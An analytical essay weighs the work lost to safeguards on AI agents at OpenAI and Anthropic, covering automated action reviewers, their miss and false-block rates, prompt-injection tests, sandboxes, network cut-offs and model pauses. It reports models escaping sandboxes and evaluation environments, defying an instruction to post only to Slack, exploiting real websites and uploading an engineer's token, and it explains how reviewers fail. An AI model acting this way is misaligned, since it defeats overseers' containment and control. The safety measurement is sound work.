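Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This measure is closer to what people want to know than a count of lines of code, because leading work involves more than writing code.

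The index still measures only a share of the work, though. Suppose people do 100 units of work a month. Claude could reach 26% by taking over 26 of those units, so the company gets the same work done with less human effort. It could also reach 26% by leading 35 units of new work on top of the 100, some of which may not have been worth a person's time. The index is the same in both cases, and it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will be ready.

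Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If they overstate Claude's role by the same amount every month, the growth is still informative, but the 26% is too high. Anthropic has checked one related use of Claude as a judge. For 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, it asked models to suggest a next step. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't automatically favor the model on this task, but the test doesn't show that Claude can judge who led a month-long project.

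OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration uses several measures and is fairly open about their limits. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. These figures measure what OpenAI puts in, so an agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to them as one that solves the problem.

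The number of experiments per active experimenter is a more direct measure of research. In records that begin in January 2025, it was highest in August 2026. But OpenAI also acquired much more computing power over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI also noticed that researchers were asking each other for less help. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. This evidence is modest but appealing, because the researchers weren't trying to make a productivity figure look good when they asked for less help. It suggests that agents are clearing up one common source of delay.

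The report also gives reasons not to treat an agent's hours as equal to a person's. An automated classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks, leaving out those with an unclear outcome. Over half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work agents are worst at, and says overall progress probably won't keep pace with the individual metrics.

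### From activity to finished work

Two large studies follow the gain further than the AI companies have. Neither is about an AI laboratory.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, and chose merged pull requests as the measure. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

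To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They couldn't just compare users with non-users, because early adopters were already unusually productive. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted put the increase at about 14% and 18%. Neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Depending on the comparison, the same records therefore support anything from a rise of about 14% to a doubling.

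There was little sign that staff were gaming the target. Pull requests got bigger, whereas splitting up work would have made them smaller, and the share that reversed an earlier change didn't rise. But people were reading less of the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to about 21%. He and colleagues say they didn't measure what the extra code was worth.

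Spending was an even worse guide than pull requests. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code grew from $42 to $856 per developer, a factor of about 20, while pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.7. By August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $856 of agent work every day and a half. This is one reason to be careful about applying the company's results to an AI laboratory.

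In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimate that autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%, and that the cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Most of that increase didn't reach users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App store downloads didn't rise to match.

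The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people are a bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula economists use for this, if we assume that both kinds of effort mattered equally at the start, is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, each relative to its starting level. (The −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25.) Raising A to 2.8, to match the 180% increase in commits, while leaving H at 1 raises output by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the result is not far from the 30% rise in releases.

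### What this does to the measured loss from a safeguard

We can use the same formula to compare two safeguards. If one slows the agents by 10%, A falls from 2.8 to 2.52 and output falls by about half a percent. If the other takes up 10% of people's effort, output falls by nearly 10%. A company that counted commits could easily conclude that the first safeguard reduces output more, because commits would clearly drop when the agents slowed down but might not drop when its staff got busier.

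Suppose a business like the one He and colleagues studied decides that a person must review every pull request. At present people review 68%. If reviewers do no more reviews than before, only 68% of the pull requests can merge, so the company's chosen measure, the number of merged pull requests, falls by 32%. The engineers who wrote them might report losing very little time, since they can start something else while they wait. If the reviewers instead keep up, the number merged doesn't fall, but the reviewers have 47% more to read and will say so in a survey. The effect on finished products depends on how much the previously unreviewed third mattered and how many serious mistakes the reviewers catch.

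Research progress is even harder to measure with figures such as pull request counts. If an agent stops to ask for approval over a weekend and nobody answers, the lost run may not affect those counts at all, even if it slows the company's progress through work that must be done in sequence.

OpenAI has published one real case in which the result depends on the choice of measure. On August 7, 2026, it restricted its unreleased Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI describes the total as largely unchanged. Measured by total computing power, the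 restriction had almost no effect, but a researcher with a question that only Astra could answer may have lost the whole week.

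## What do approval prompts and blocked actions cost?

An approval prompt takes some of an engineer's attention and usually holds up her agent until she answers. A blocked action forces the agent to find another way or stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published counts of these events among their own staff.

### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI as an illustration. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so they needed no approval. The other 720 needed permission to leave it and went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

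The reviewer therefore approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99.0%. OpenAI measured 99.1% on a sample of internal traffic from March 2026. Including the actions that stayed in the sandbox, 9,993 of 10,000 went ahead, or 99.93%. If a person had answered every request, there would have been 720 stops instead of three, a 240-fold difference that OpenAI reports as roughly 200-fold. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on a count of only three stops. With four stops it would have been 180-fold, and with two, 360-fold.

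The sandbox accounts for more of the 99.93% than the reviewer does, since 92.8% of actions would have gone ahead even if the reviewer had refused all 720 requests. The 720 stops are close to a worst case for manual approval, because an engineer can allow a whole type of action for the rest of a session, and some OpenAI staff had written much looser rules than that.

The approval rate means little without the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI measured that share on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few real ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions in which planted instructions led the agent to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included planted instructions to delete or tamper with data, the second figure fell to 90.2%, mainly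 because the reviewer rated the extra cases as not serious enough to refuse.

A test by the firm Trajectory Labs produced less favorable results. Planted instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model working under this reviewer, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access. The test used an earlier version of the reviewer and a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built itself. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned and paid for the test.

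### What 720 prompts would take

OpenAI hasn't published how long staff take to read and answer a prompt. If we assume 20 seconds each, the 720 prompts take four hours of staff time and three stops take one minute. The stops would take 15 minutes if each needed five minutes of thought, which is plausible because the reviewer has already dealt with the easy cases. At five seconds each, the prompts would take one hour, which may be closer to how people answer once approval fatigue sets in.

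Whether four hours is a lot depends on how long 10,000 actions take, which the snapshot doesn't include. Anthropic's August figures work out to about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. At that pace, one agent would need about 220 hours for 10,000 actions and would ask for permission about every 18 minutes. Someone supervising four such agents would get a prompt roughly every five minutes and spend about 7% of their time answering them. This estimate mixes two companies' data, so it is only rough.

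The agents lose much more time than the people. If the engineer takes five minutes on average to notice a prompt, 720 prompts leave her agents idle for 60 hours. An automated reviewer answers within seconds. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an academic comparison of several reviewers, reports a median of 3.3 seconds per decision for a model that reads the conversation and the proposed command. At that speed, 720 decisions take about 40 minutes. The real total would be somewhat higher, because one decision in 20 took more than 11 seconds.

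### Anthropic's two stages

Auto mode's reviewer has two stages, a quick filter and then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls, such as commands, searches and edits, made by its employees' agents. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the number wrongly blocked fell from about 850 to about 40.

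The second stage examines only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release some of those but can't catch any that the filter missed. In practice, adding it increases the number of dangerous actions missed. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

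In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. The 17% miss rate represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

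To weigh the two kinds of error, we need to know how common dangerous actions are. Suppose they make up one call in 1,000, or ten in 10,000. Over those 10,000 calls, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. With both stages running, the reviewer blocks about 48 calls, of which eight are dangerous, so there are about five false blocks for every dangerous action it stops. The second stage looks very worthwhile if the typical accident wastes an afternoon, but much less so if it wipes out a week of training.

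### How often a session meets a false block

A rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent can make hundreds of calls in one session. Suppose a session has 200 reviewed calls, all harmless, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block. The chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%,

and the average is 0.8 per session. With the filter alone, the average would be 17, close to the 20 refusals at which auto mode stops and turns to a person.

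False blocks probably aren't independent, since a reviewer that wrongly blocks one command is likely to block the next attempt at the same thing. If they always came in groups of four, the average would still be 0.8 per session, but only about 18% of sessions would have any, and those would have at least four. Auto mode stops after three refusals in a row. Independent errors would cause that in about one session in 80,000, but if the four blocks in a group came one after another, every affected session would reach the limit.

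Anthropic reports that at one customer, the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, counting correct refusals. If each reviewed call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the rate Anthropic measured on its own staff, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed calls would include a false block. So either Gusto's sessions are short, its refusals cluster in certain sessions, or its false block rate is lower than the one for Anthropic's staff.

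Some of the clustering may have disappeared. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, reports that since a September 22, 2026 release, auto mode no longer retries an action that its safety check blocked. Instead, it explains why the action was blocked.

### What happens after a refusal

How much a false block disrupts the work depends mostly on what the agent does next. Auto mode lets the agent carry on, so Anthropic says a false block leads to a single retry. Codex also lets the agent continue, but only by a materially safer route; otherwise the agent has to stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews.

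Suppose a retry takes one minute and an agent that stops waits 30 minutes for its user. In OpenAI's snapshot, three of the seven refusals ended in a stop, so the average refusal would delay the agent by

1 + (3/7 × 30) ≈ 14 minutes.

If every refusal stopped the agent, the delay would be at least 30 minutes. If a refusal instead ended the session and threw away its work, a false block at a random point in a four-hour run would waste two hours on average, and more than half of the 200-call sessions above would never finish.

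Refusals disrupted the work even when the agent continued. OpenAI counts the agent's alternative as acceptable in more than half of cases, but it doesn't report how long the alternatives took or whether the results were as good. An engineer who knows that an action is harmless can overrule the refusal, but her approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the same reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors user overrides and the delay the reviewer adds, but they don't give a number for either.

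Tests by Wu and colleagues give some idea of how much work goes unfinished. They used 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. Without a reviewer, an agent safely completed 57.4% of the tasks. When they added each of four existing reviewers that judge an action by its text, one at a time, the agent safely completed between 44.7% and 53.1%, and it declined or paused to ask more often. Harm fell only from 19.7% of tasks to between 15.0% and 18.8%, a small improvement for the amount of work lost. But every task contained a danger, so the loss on routine work should be much smaller.

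### Delay and tokens

A reviewer also uses computing power, which companies usually count in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warns customers of a small effect on token use, cost and delay. The design limits this overhead by letting file reads and edits inside the project skip the reviewer and by keeping the filter's answer to a single token. When the second stage runs, it reads almost exactly the same text as the filter, so the system can reuse most of the earlier processing.

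Anthropic stopped charging its subscribers for this overhead in August 2026, and *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that by September 19 it had stopped charging Enterprise and API customers too. This doesn't change the cost of Anthropic's own internal use, because the company still has to run the reviewer on processors that could be doing other work.

OpenAI's reviewer is itself an agent, which reasons briefly before it answers and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complains that the reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models the customer had chosen, in a month with 12,092 turns in total. This is one anecdote, and a reviewer's turn may be much shorter than a working agent's, but it is still a warning that the overhead depends on how often agents ask for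 permission. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the model calls for their own reviewer cost about two cents a task.

### Why the two companies' rates don't compare

OpenAI and Anthropic are counting different things, so OpenAI's seven refusals and Anthropic's 40 don't show that OpenAI's reviewer gets in the way less.

| | OpenAI's snapshot | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 agent actions | 10,000 tool calls |
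| Sent to the reviewer | 720 | Not stated |
| Refused | 7, rightly or wrongly | About 40, counted as false blocks |
| Share of the total | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Share of reviewed actions | 1.0% | 0.4% if all were reviewed, otherwise more |

At OpenAI's rates, and again assuming independence, the chance of at least one refusal is 13% in a run of 200 actions and 86% in a run of 200 *reviewed* actions. A refusal rate is therefore ambiguous without its denominator, which could be all actions or only reviewed ones.

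The manual alternatives also differ in what needs approval. Codex can edit project files and run commands inside its sandbox without asking. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most edits, commands and network access, and only reading needs no approval. Replacing Claude Code's prompts with a reviewer would probably remove more stops per 10,000 actions than OpenAI's snapshot shows, even if the two reviewers were equally good.

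It's also hard to tell whether a blocked action was harmless. OpenAI measured its 99.1% on requests that users had approved, but users may have been wrong to approve the ones that were refused. In an experiment Anthropic reported, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary approval prompt. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have been less careful than an AI company's staff would be. But if users approve dangerous commands anywhere near as often as the testers did, their approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless.

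Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined that the calls behind its own 0.4% false-block rate were harmless. If it treated all ordinary employee traffic as harmless, some of the 40 blocks it counted as false were correct, and the published rate slightly overstates the friction.

### An outside test with far higher error rates

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. Both rates are far higher than Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, mostly because the two evaluations used different work.

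The AmPermBench benchmark contains 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many targets they could match, and whether the targets are in development or production systems. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster with several similarly named jobs, some of them off limits. A fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorised.

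Ji and colleagues ran the requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with auto mode on, and the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A stronger Claude model judged each action against the rule, and a human checker agreed with its judgment in 44 of 50 cases. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones.

Many of the missed actions never reached the reviewer. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. In the test environment, those files included the lists of jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead. If we leave out all 93 edits, the reviewer missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). The false block rate rises because the 42 safe edits are no longer counted.

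The reviewer still did badly on the actions it saw, and the choice of tasks matters most here. More than half of the actions in AmPermBench were unsafe, and the benchmark was designed to place forbidden targets next to permitted ones. The reviewer can't see the results of commands, so it often can't tell whose job it is looking at. Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's.

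Together, the two sets of results imply an upper limit on how often employees' agents do this kind of work. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 31.9% of harmless calls on such tasks, those calls made up at most about 1.3% of the harmless calls in Anthropic's sample, because a larger share would have pushed the overall rate of wrongly blocked calls above 0.4%. This assumes that both tests used the same version of the reviewer and counted calls in the same way.

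Retries also inflate the count of false blocks. Thirteen of the 22 came from requests to restart services, where the agent retried blocked commands one by one and each attempt counted separately. Ji and colleagues ran each request only once, in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed auto mode to give the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic says the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7% on a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research.

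AmPermBench still shows where false blocks are more common. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of safe actions on development systems and 34.8% on production systems. A researcher who manages jobs on a shared cluster all day may therefore run into false blocks far more often than the company average suggests. The benefit to her may be modest, since the agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode on, compared with 38 without any permission checks.

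### Giving the reviewer more to go on

Making a reviewer stricter tends to produce more false blocks if it judges only the text of a command. To show this, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless one that had the same user request and command. Only the code that the command would run differed. A model that saw the whole conversation but not the code's effects let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

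Auto mode was at the lenient end, blocking only four of the 102 twins (3.9%), but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's, so these aren't the error rates that Anthropic's staff would see. The 3.9% is also a share of tasks, so it's hard to compare with a rate per call.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command before anyone approves it. It saves the state of an isolated environment with no network access, runs the command there, and gives the reviewer a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to reach. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the saved state. With that report, the same reviewer model blocked 1.0% of the twins, and only 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. This process added about half a second to each allowed command.

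Better evidence reduced both kinds of error here, whereas Anthropic's second stage reduced one and increased the other. However, Caper can't undo anything that happens outside its isolated environment. It could safely try out the agent's fix to a failing test, but it couldn't start a job on a shared cluster and then undo it.

### Do fewer prompts mean more finished work?

Anthropic says that users on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs", which it attributes to agents working longer without interruption. That is quite believable, but the figure comes with no explanation of who was compared with whom, and people chose for themselves whether to switch.

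Developers who already use agents heavily have the most to gain from fewer prompts, so they are probably the most likely to adopt auto mode. If they were already merging ten pull requests a month while everyone else merged eight, the adopters would be 25% ahead even if auto mode had no effect. He et al. found this pattern among early adopters of AI at the software company they studied. Longer autonomous runs may also increase the number of pull requests without increasing the number that anyone needs.

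Anthropic's rollout of auto mode offers a better comparison. From August 14, 2026, auto mode was the default for new sessions on the Team plan but stayed optional on the Enterprise plan for at least some weeks. If output rose more among Team customers than among Enterprise customers after that date, self-selection would be a much weaker explanation. The 25% figure appeared a week before the switch, so it can't reflect the switch's effects. The same comparison would be harder among Anthropic's staff, because auto mode is already their default and anyone who still approves actions by hand has presumably chosen to.

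## What is lost when networks, credentials or whole models are out of reach?

When an automated reviewer refuses a command, the refusal leaves a record. Other safeguards put things such as a website, a login or the newest model out of the agent's reach altogether, and some of the work lost this way never appears in any log.

### Four kinds of loss

Suppose an engineer's agent needs a dataset from a website that the company's network policy blocks. The task may fail, or the agent may finish it by a slower route, perhaps by rebuilding the data from files it already has. Or the engineer may get the site unblocked, which takes some of her time and an administrator's. Next time, she may not give the agent that kind of task.

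A network log records the request that the policy blocked. The company has to match that entry with a record of the whole session to learn whether the task failed or how long the workaround took. If the engineer never starts the task, the log has no entry for it.

Counting blocks can therefore be misleading. Suppose staff have 100 tasks a month that need a blocked site. In January they try all 100. By March they have learned not to try 60 of them, so the number of blocked tasks falls by 60%, although the policy is the same and staff are getting less done. The number would fall just as much if administrators had unblocked the sites needed for those 60 tasks, which would be an improvement.

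An agent that tries the same address 50 times produces 50 blocked requests for one task, while an agent that gives up after one attempt produces only one and may lose the whole task. A task that nobody gives to an agent isn't always lost, because an engineer may do it by hand. If that takes her two hours and the agent would have needed 20 minutes of her attention, she loses an hour and 40 minutes.

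### OpenAI's settings for Codex

OpenAI has published parts of the configuration that governs its employees' use of Codex. Staff have to run Codex in its sandbox, but one setting automatically lets it write to the user's development folder, so an engineer who keeps several projects there doesn't have to grant access to each one.

Connections to the internet go through a proxy, a program that checks each destination first. The published example allows a Microsoft login page and OpenAI's own domains. It also lets the agent connect to programs on the same computer, which is useful because engineers often test a web service by running it on their own machine. The list is a short example, so it doesn't show how much of the internet OpenAI's staff can reach through Codex.

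Codex's web search can fetch pages only from OpenAI's cache, a store of saved copies. For the manual of a well-known software package, a saved copy is normally as good as the live page. But the copy is outdated if the page has changed since it was saved, and Codex can't read the page at all if the cache has no copy. An agent that reads an outdated manual may write code that doesn't work, even though the log would record a successful search.

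OpenAI also sets rules for individual commands based on how they begin. Codex can inspect a cluster and view or list pull requests without approval, even though these commands run outside the sandbox. Other rules can block particular dangerous commands or send them for approval. An automated reviewer handles many of the remaining requests to leave the sandbox.

OpenAI uses its Codex logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks the agent or prompts the user, and where the settings need adjusting. It hasn't published how often either happens. Since the logs cover the whole session, OpenAI could also count how many blocked tasks the agent finished anyway.

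Tasks that nobody attempts are harder to find, but OpenAI could look for them by comparing teams. It can test different configurations by team, user group or environment. If one team can reach a site and a similar team can't, a difference in the tasks they give their agents would suggest what the second team has stopped trying. OpenAI doesn't say whether it makes this comparison.

### Closed networks and fewer logins at Anthropic

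During the security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Administrators of such a network have to anticipate every destination that legitimate work needs, and any omission obstructs that work. If they blocked only a list of forbidden sites instead, any dangerous site they left out would be a security hole. OpenAI's policy for Codex is a compromise in which the agent asks about unfamiliar destinations, but there may be nobody to answer when a job runs on a cluster overnight.

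The timing of a block can matter more than the number of blocks. Suppose a job runs on 100 processors for six hours and then tries to send its results to an outside service. If the network blocks the upload and the results aren't saved elsewhere, the job has wasted 600 processor-hours. A block in the first minute would have wasted less than two. Anthropic doesn't describe how staff get a destination approved or how long approval takes.

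Anthropic also cut back standing access to the systems where it keeps customer data and model weights, so fewer employees and automated programs now have it. An account with standing access can get into a system at any time. The usual alternative is to request access when it's needed and lose it afterwards.

The burden of losing standing access depends mostly on how many people were using it. Suppose 200 people lose it, each needs the system twice a month, and each request for access takes 15 minutes. Together they spend 100 hours a month on requests. If only 20 of them ever used the system, the total is 10 hours, and the other 180 lose nothing. Removing unused accounts is therefore well worth doing, because each one is a possible way in for an attacker or a misbehaving agent. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it removed.

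Some of the other changes probably took a lot of work at the start and little afterwards. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and it retired some shared services and old configurations. Anyone whose code relied on the old arrangements would have had to change it. Staff might report a great deal of friction if surveyed in the month of the changes, but almost none six months later.

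Credentials can sometimes be kept out of an agent's reach without stopping any legitimate work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code does this for GitHub. The engineer's real credential stays outside the sandbox. The agent uses a narrower credential to contact a proxy, which checks details such as whether the agent is pushing to the right branch and then attaches the real one. One of Anthropic's internal agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a cluster. An agent in this setup couldn't do that, because it never has the token, but it can still push its code.

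### How a sandbox can reduce friction

A sandbox can also reduce how often an agent has to stop to ask for permission. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code.

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before most commands, because a command could affect anything the engineer could reach. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files only in the current folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits on the agent and any program it starts. Commands inside the sandbox can do much less damage, so the agent can run them without asking and prompts the user only when it tries to reach something outside.

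With an 84% reduction, 100 prompts become 16. If each takes 20 seconds to answer, the engineer spends about five minutes on them instead of 33. If she takes five minutes to notice each one, her agent waits 80 minutes in total instead of more than eight hours.

The engineer's real saving may be smaller, because the prompts that disappear are probably the easiest to answer. If the 16 that remain concern unfamiliar servers or files outside the project and take a minute each, she spends 16 minutes on them, and her saving is about half rather than 84%.

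Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind the figure, the period it covers or how it made the comparison. The figure also counts only prompts. If an agent tries to reach a blocked file, gets an error and gives up without asking, both the number of prompts and the amount of finished work fall. Anthropic said the reduction was safe but didn't say how many tasks failed inside the sandbox.

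A sandbox adds friction compared with letting an agent do anything without asking, but it removes friction compared with having the agent ask before almost every command, because the agent can do much more on its own. The 84% figure dates from when people answered the prompts themselves. Now that auto mode is the default inside Anthropic, a sandbox would save staff less time, because an automated reviewer already handles most of the requests that would have interrupted them.

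### Research without the live internet

By October 2026, OpenAI had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training. It built what it calls an "offline world", a cached version of the web where the models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement.

OpenAI says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Some evaluations still need it. For instance, it is hard to use saved pages to test whether an agent can book a table on a real restaurant's website, because the site has to respond to what the agent does.

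The same month, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations after finding that its models had bypassed safeguards and exploited flaws in real websites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. The restriction is to last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

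A discontinued evaluation is an unusually visible example of work that nobody attempts any more. Anthropic gets no result for its next model, so it can't use the test to compare that model with earlier ones or with those of competitors that still run it. Moving an evaluation offline takes staff time, and the offline version may be easier or harder than the original, so a change in the score could come from the test instead of the model.

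Companies can reduce these losses by leaving a few narrow connections open, but agents could escape through any of them. In an update on its July incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that the evaluation environment had no direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a service that stores software packages so that machines cut off from the internet can still install them.

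OpenAI then cut back its remaining connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It had its own agents attack the environment (red-teaming), and they found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A service that lets isolated agents install software may save engineers a lot of trouble, but someone has to keep testing it. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI as saying it has reserved substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming, which leaves less for research.

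### When staff lose a whole model

If a company withdraws a model, its staff can usually go back to an older one. They lose only the difference in what the two models can do, which may be small for fixing a test and very large for a problem the older model can't solve.

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to the model that year because it had taken unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the post appeared on July 20. The post doesn't say how long the pause lasted or how many people lost access.

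In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post a benchmark's results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them to GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, found one and uploaded the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Anyone who measured the sandbox's effect by counting failed steps would have concluded that it hindered the new model less, when the model had in fact broken out of it.

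When the model became available again, it had a new monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The user can continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI describes the first version of these safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and says it has been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how common those interruptions were.

The stoppages after the Hugging Face incident affected more people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused some frontier-model inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them) in its research clusters because its research environments had failed to contain its models. The pause covered runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, abilities that include most of what makes an agent useful.

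OpenAI restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then decided workload by workload what could resume. One researcher may therefore have waited days and another weeks, so a single figure for the length of this pause would mean very little. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not estimate either.

OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted a research prototype that had taken part in the attack, and barred researchers from using it. The company had never intended to release this model, so losing it affected research but not customers.

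The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were safe to train at that scale.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the August 7 restriction on Astra, which stopped any internal work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, so the delay had a greater effect on work to make models more capable.

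On September 20, OpenAI paused frontier training again after a configuration error let a model get outside its offline environment. This pause also covered internal inference with OpenAI's frontier models. OpenAI resumed both on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some use of powerful models evidently continued during the pause, since OpenAI used teams of agents to look for further weaknesses.

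This pause may have inflated the growth figures that OpenAI published later. The median researcher's agent use was 62% higher in October than in September, but researchers went without frontier models for 11 days of September. If the September figure is an average for the whole month and use fell by half during those days, the pause lowered that average by about 18%, and the underlying growth was about 32%. If researchers switched to other models, the effect would be much smaller.

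### Reviews before staff get a model

A company can also withhold a new model from its staff until the model passes a review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Employees therefore can't use a new model for practical work until it passes the review before internal deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases, but it doesn't say how long that review takes.

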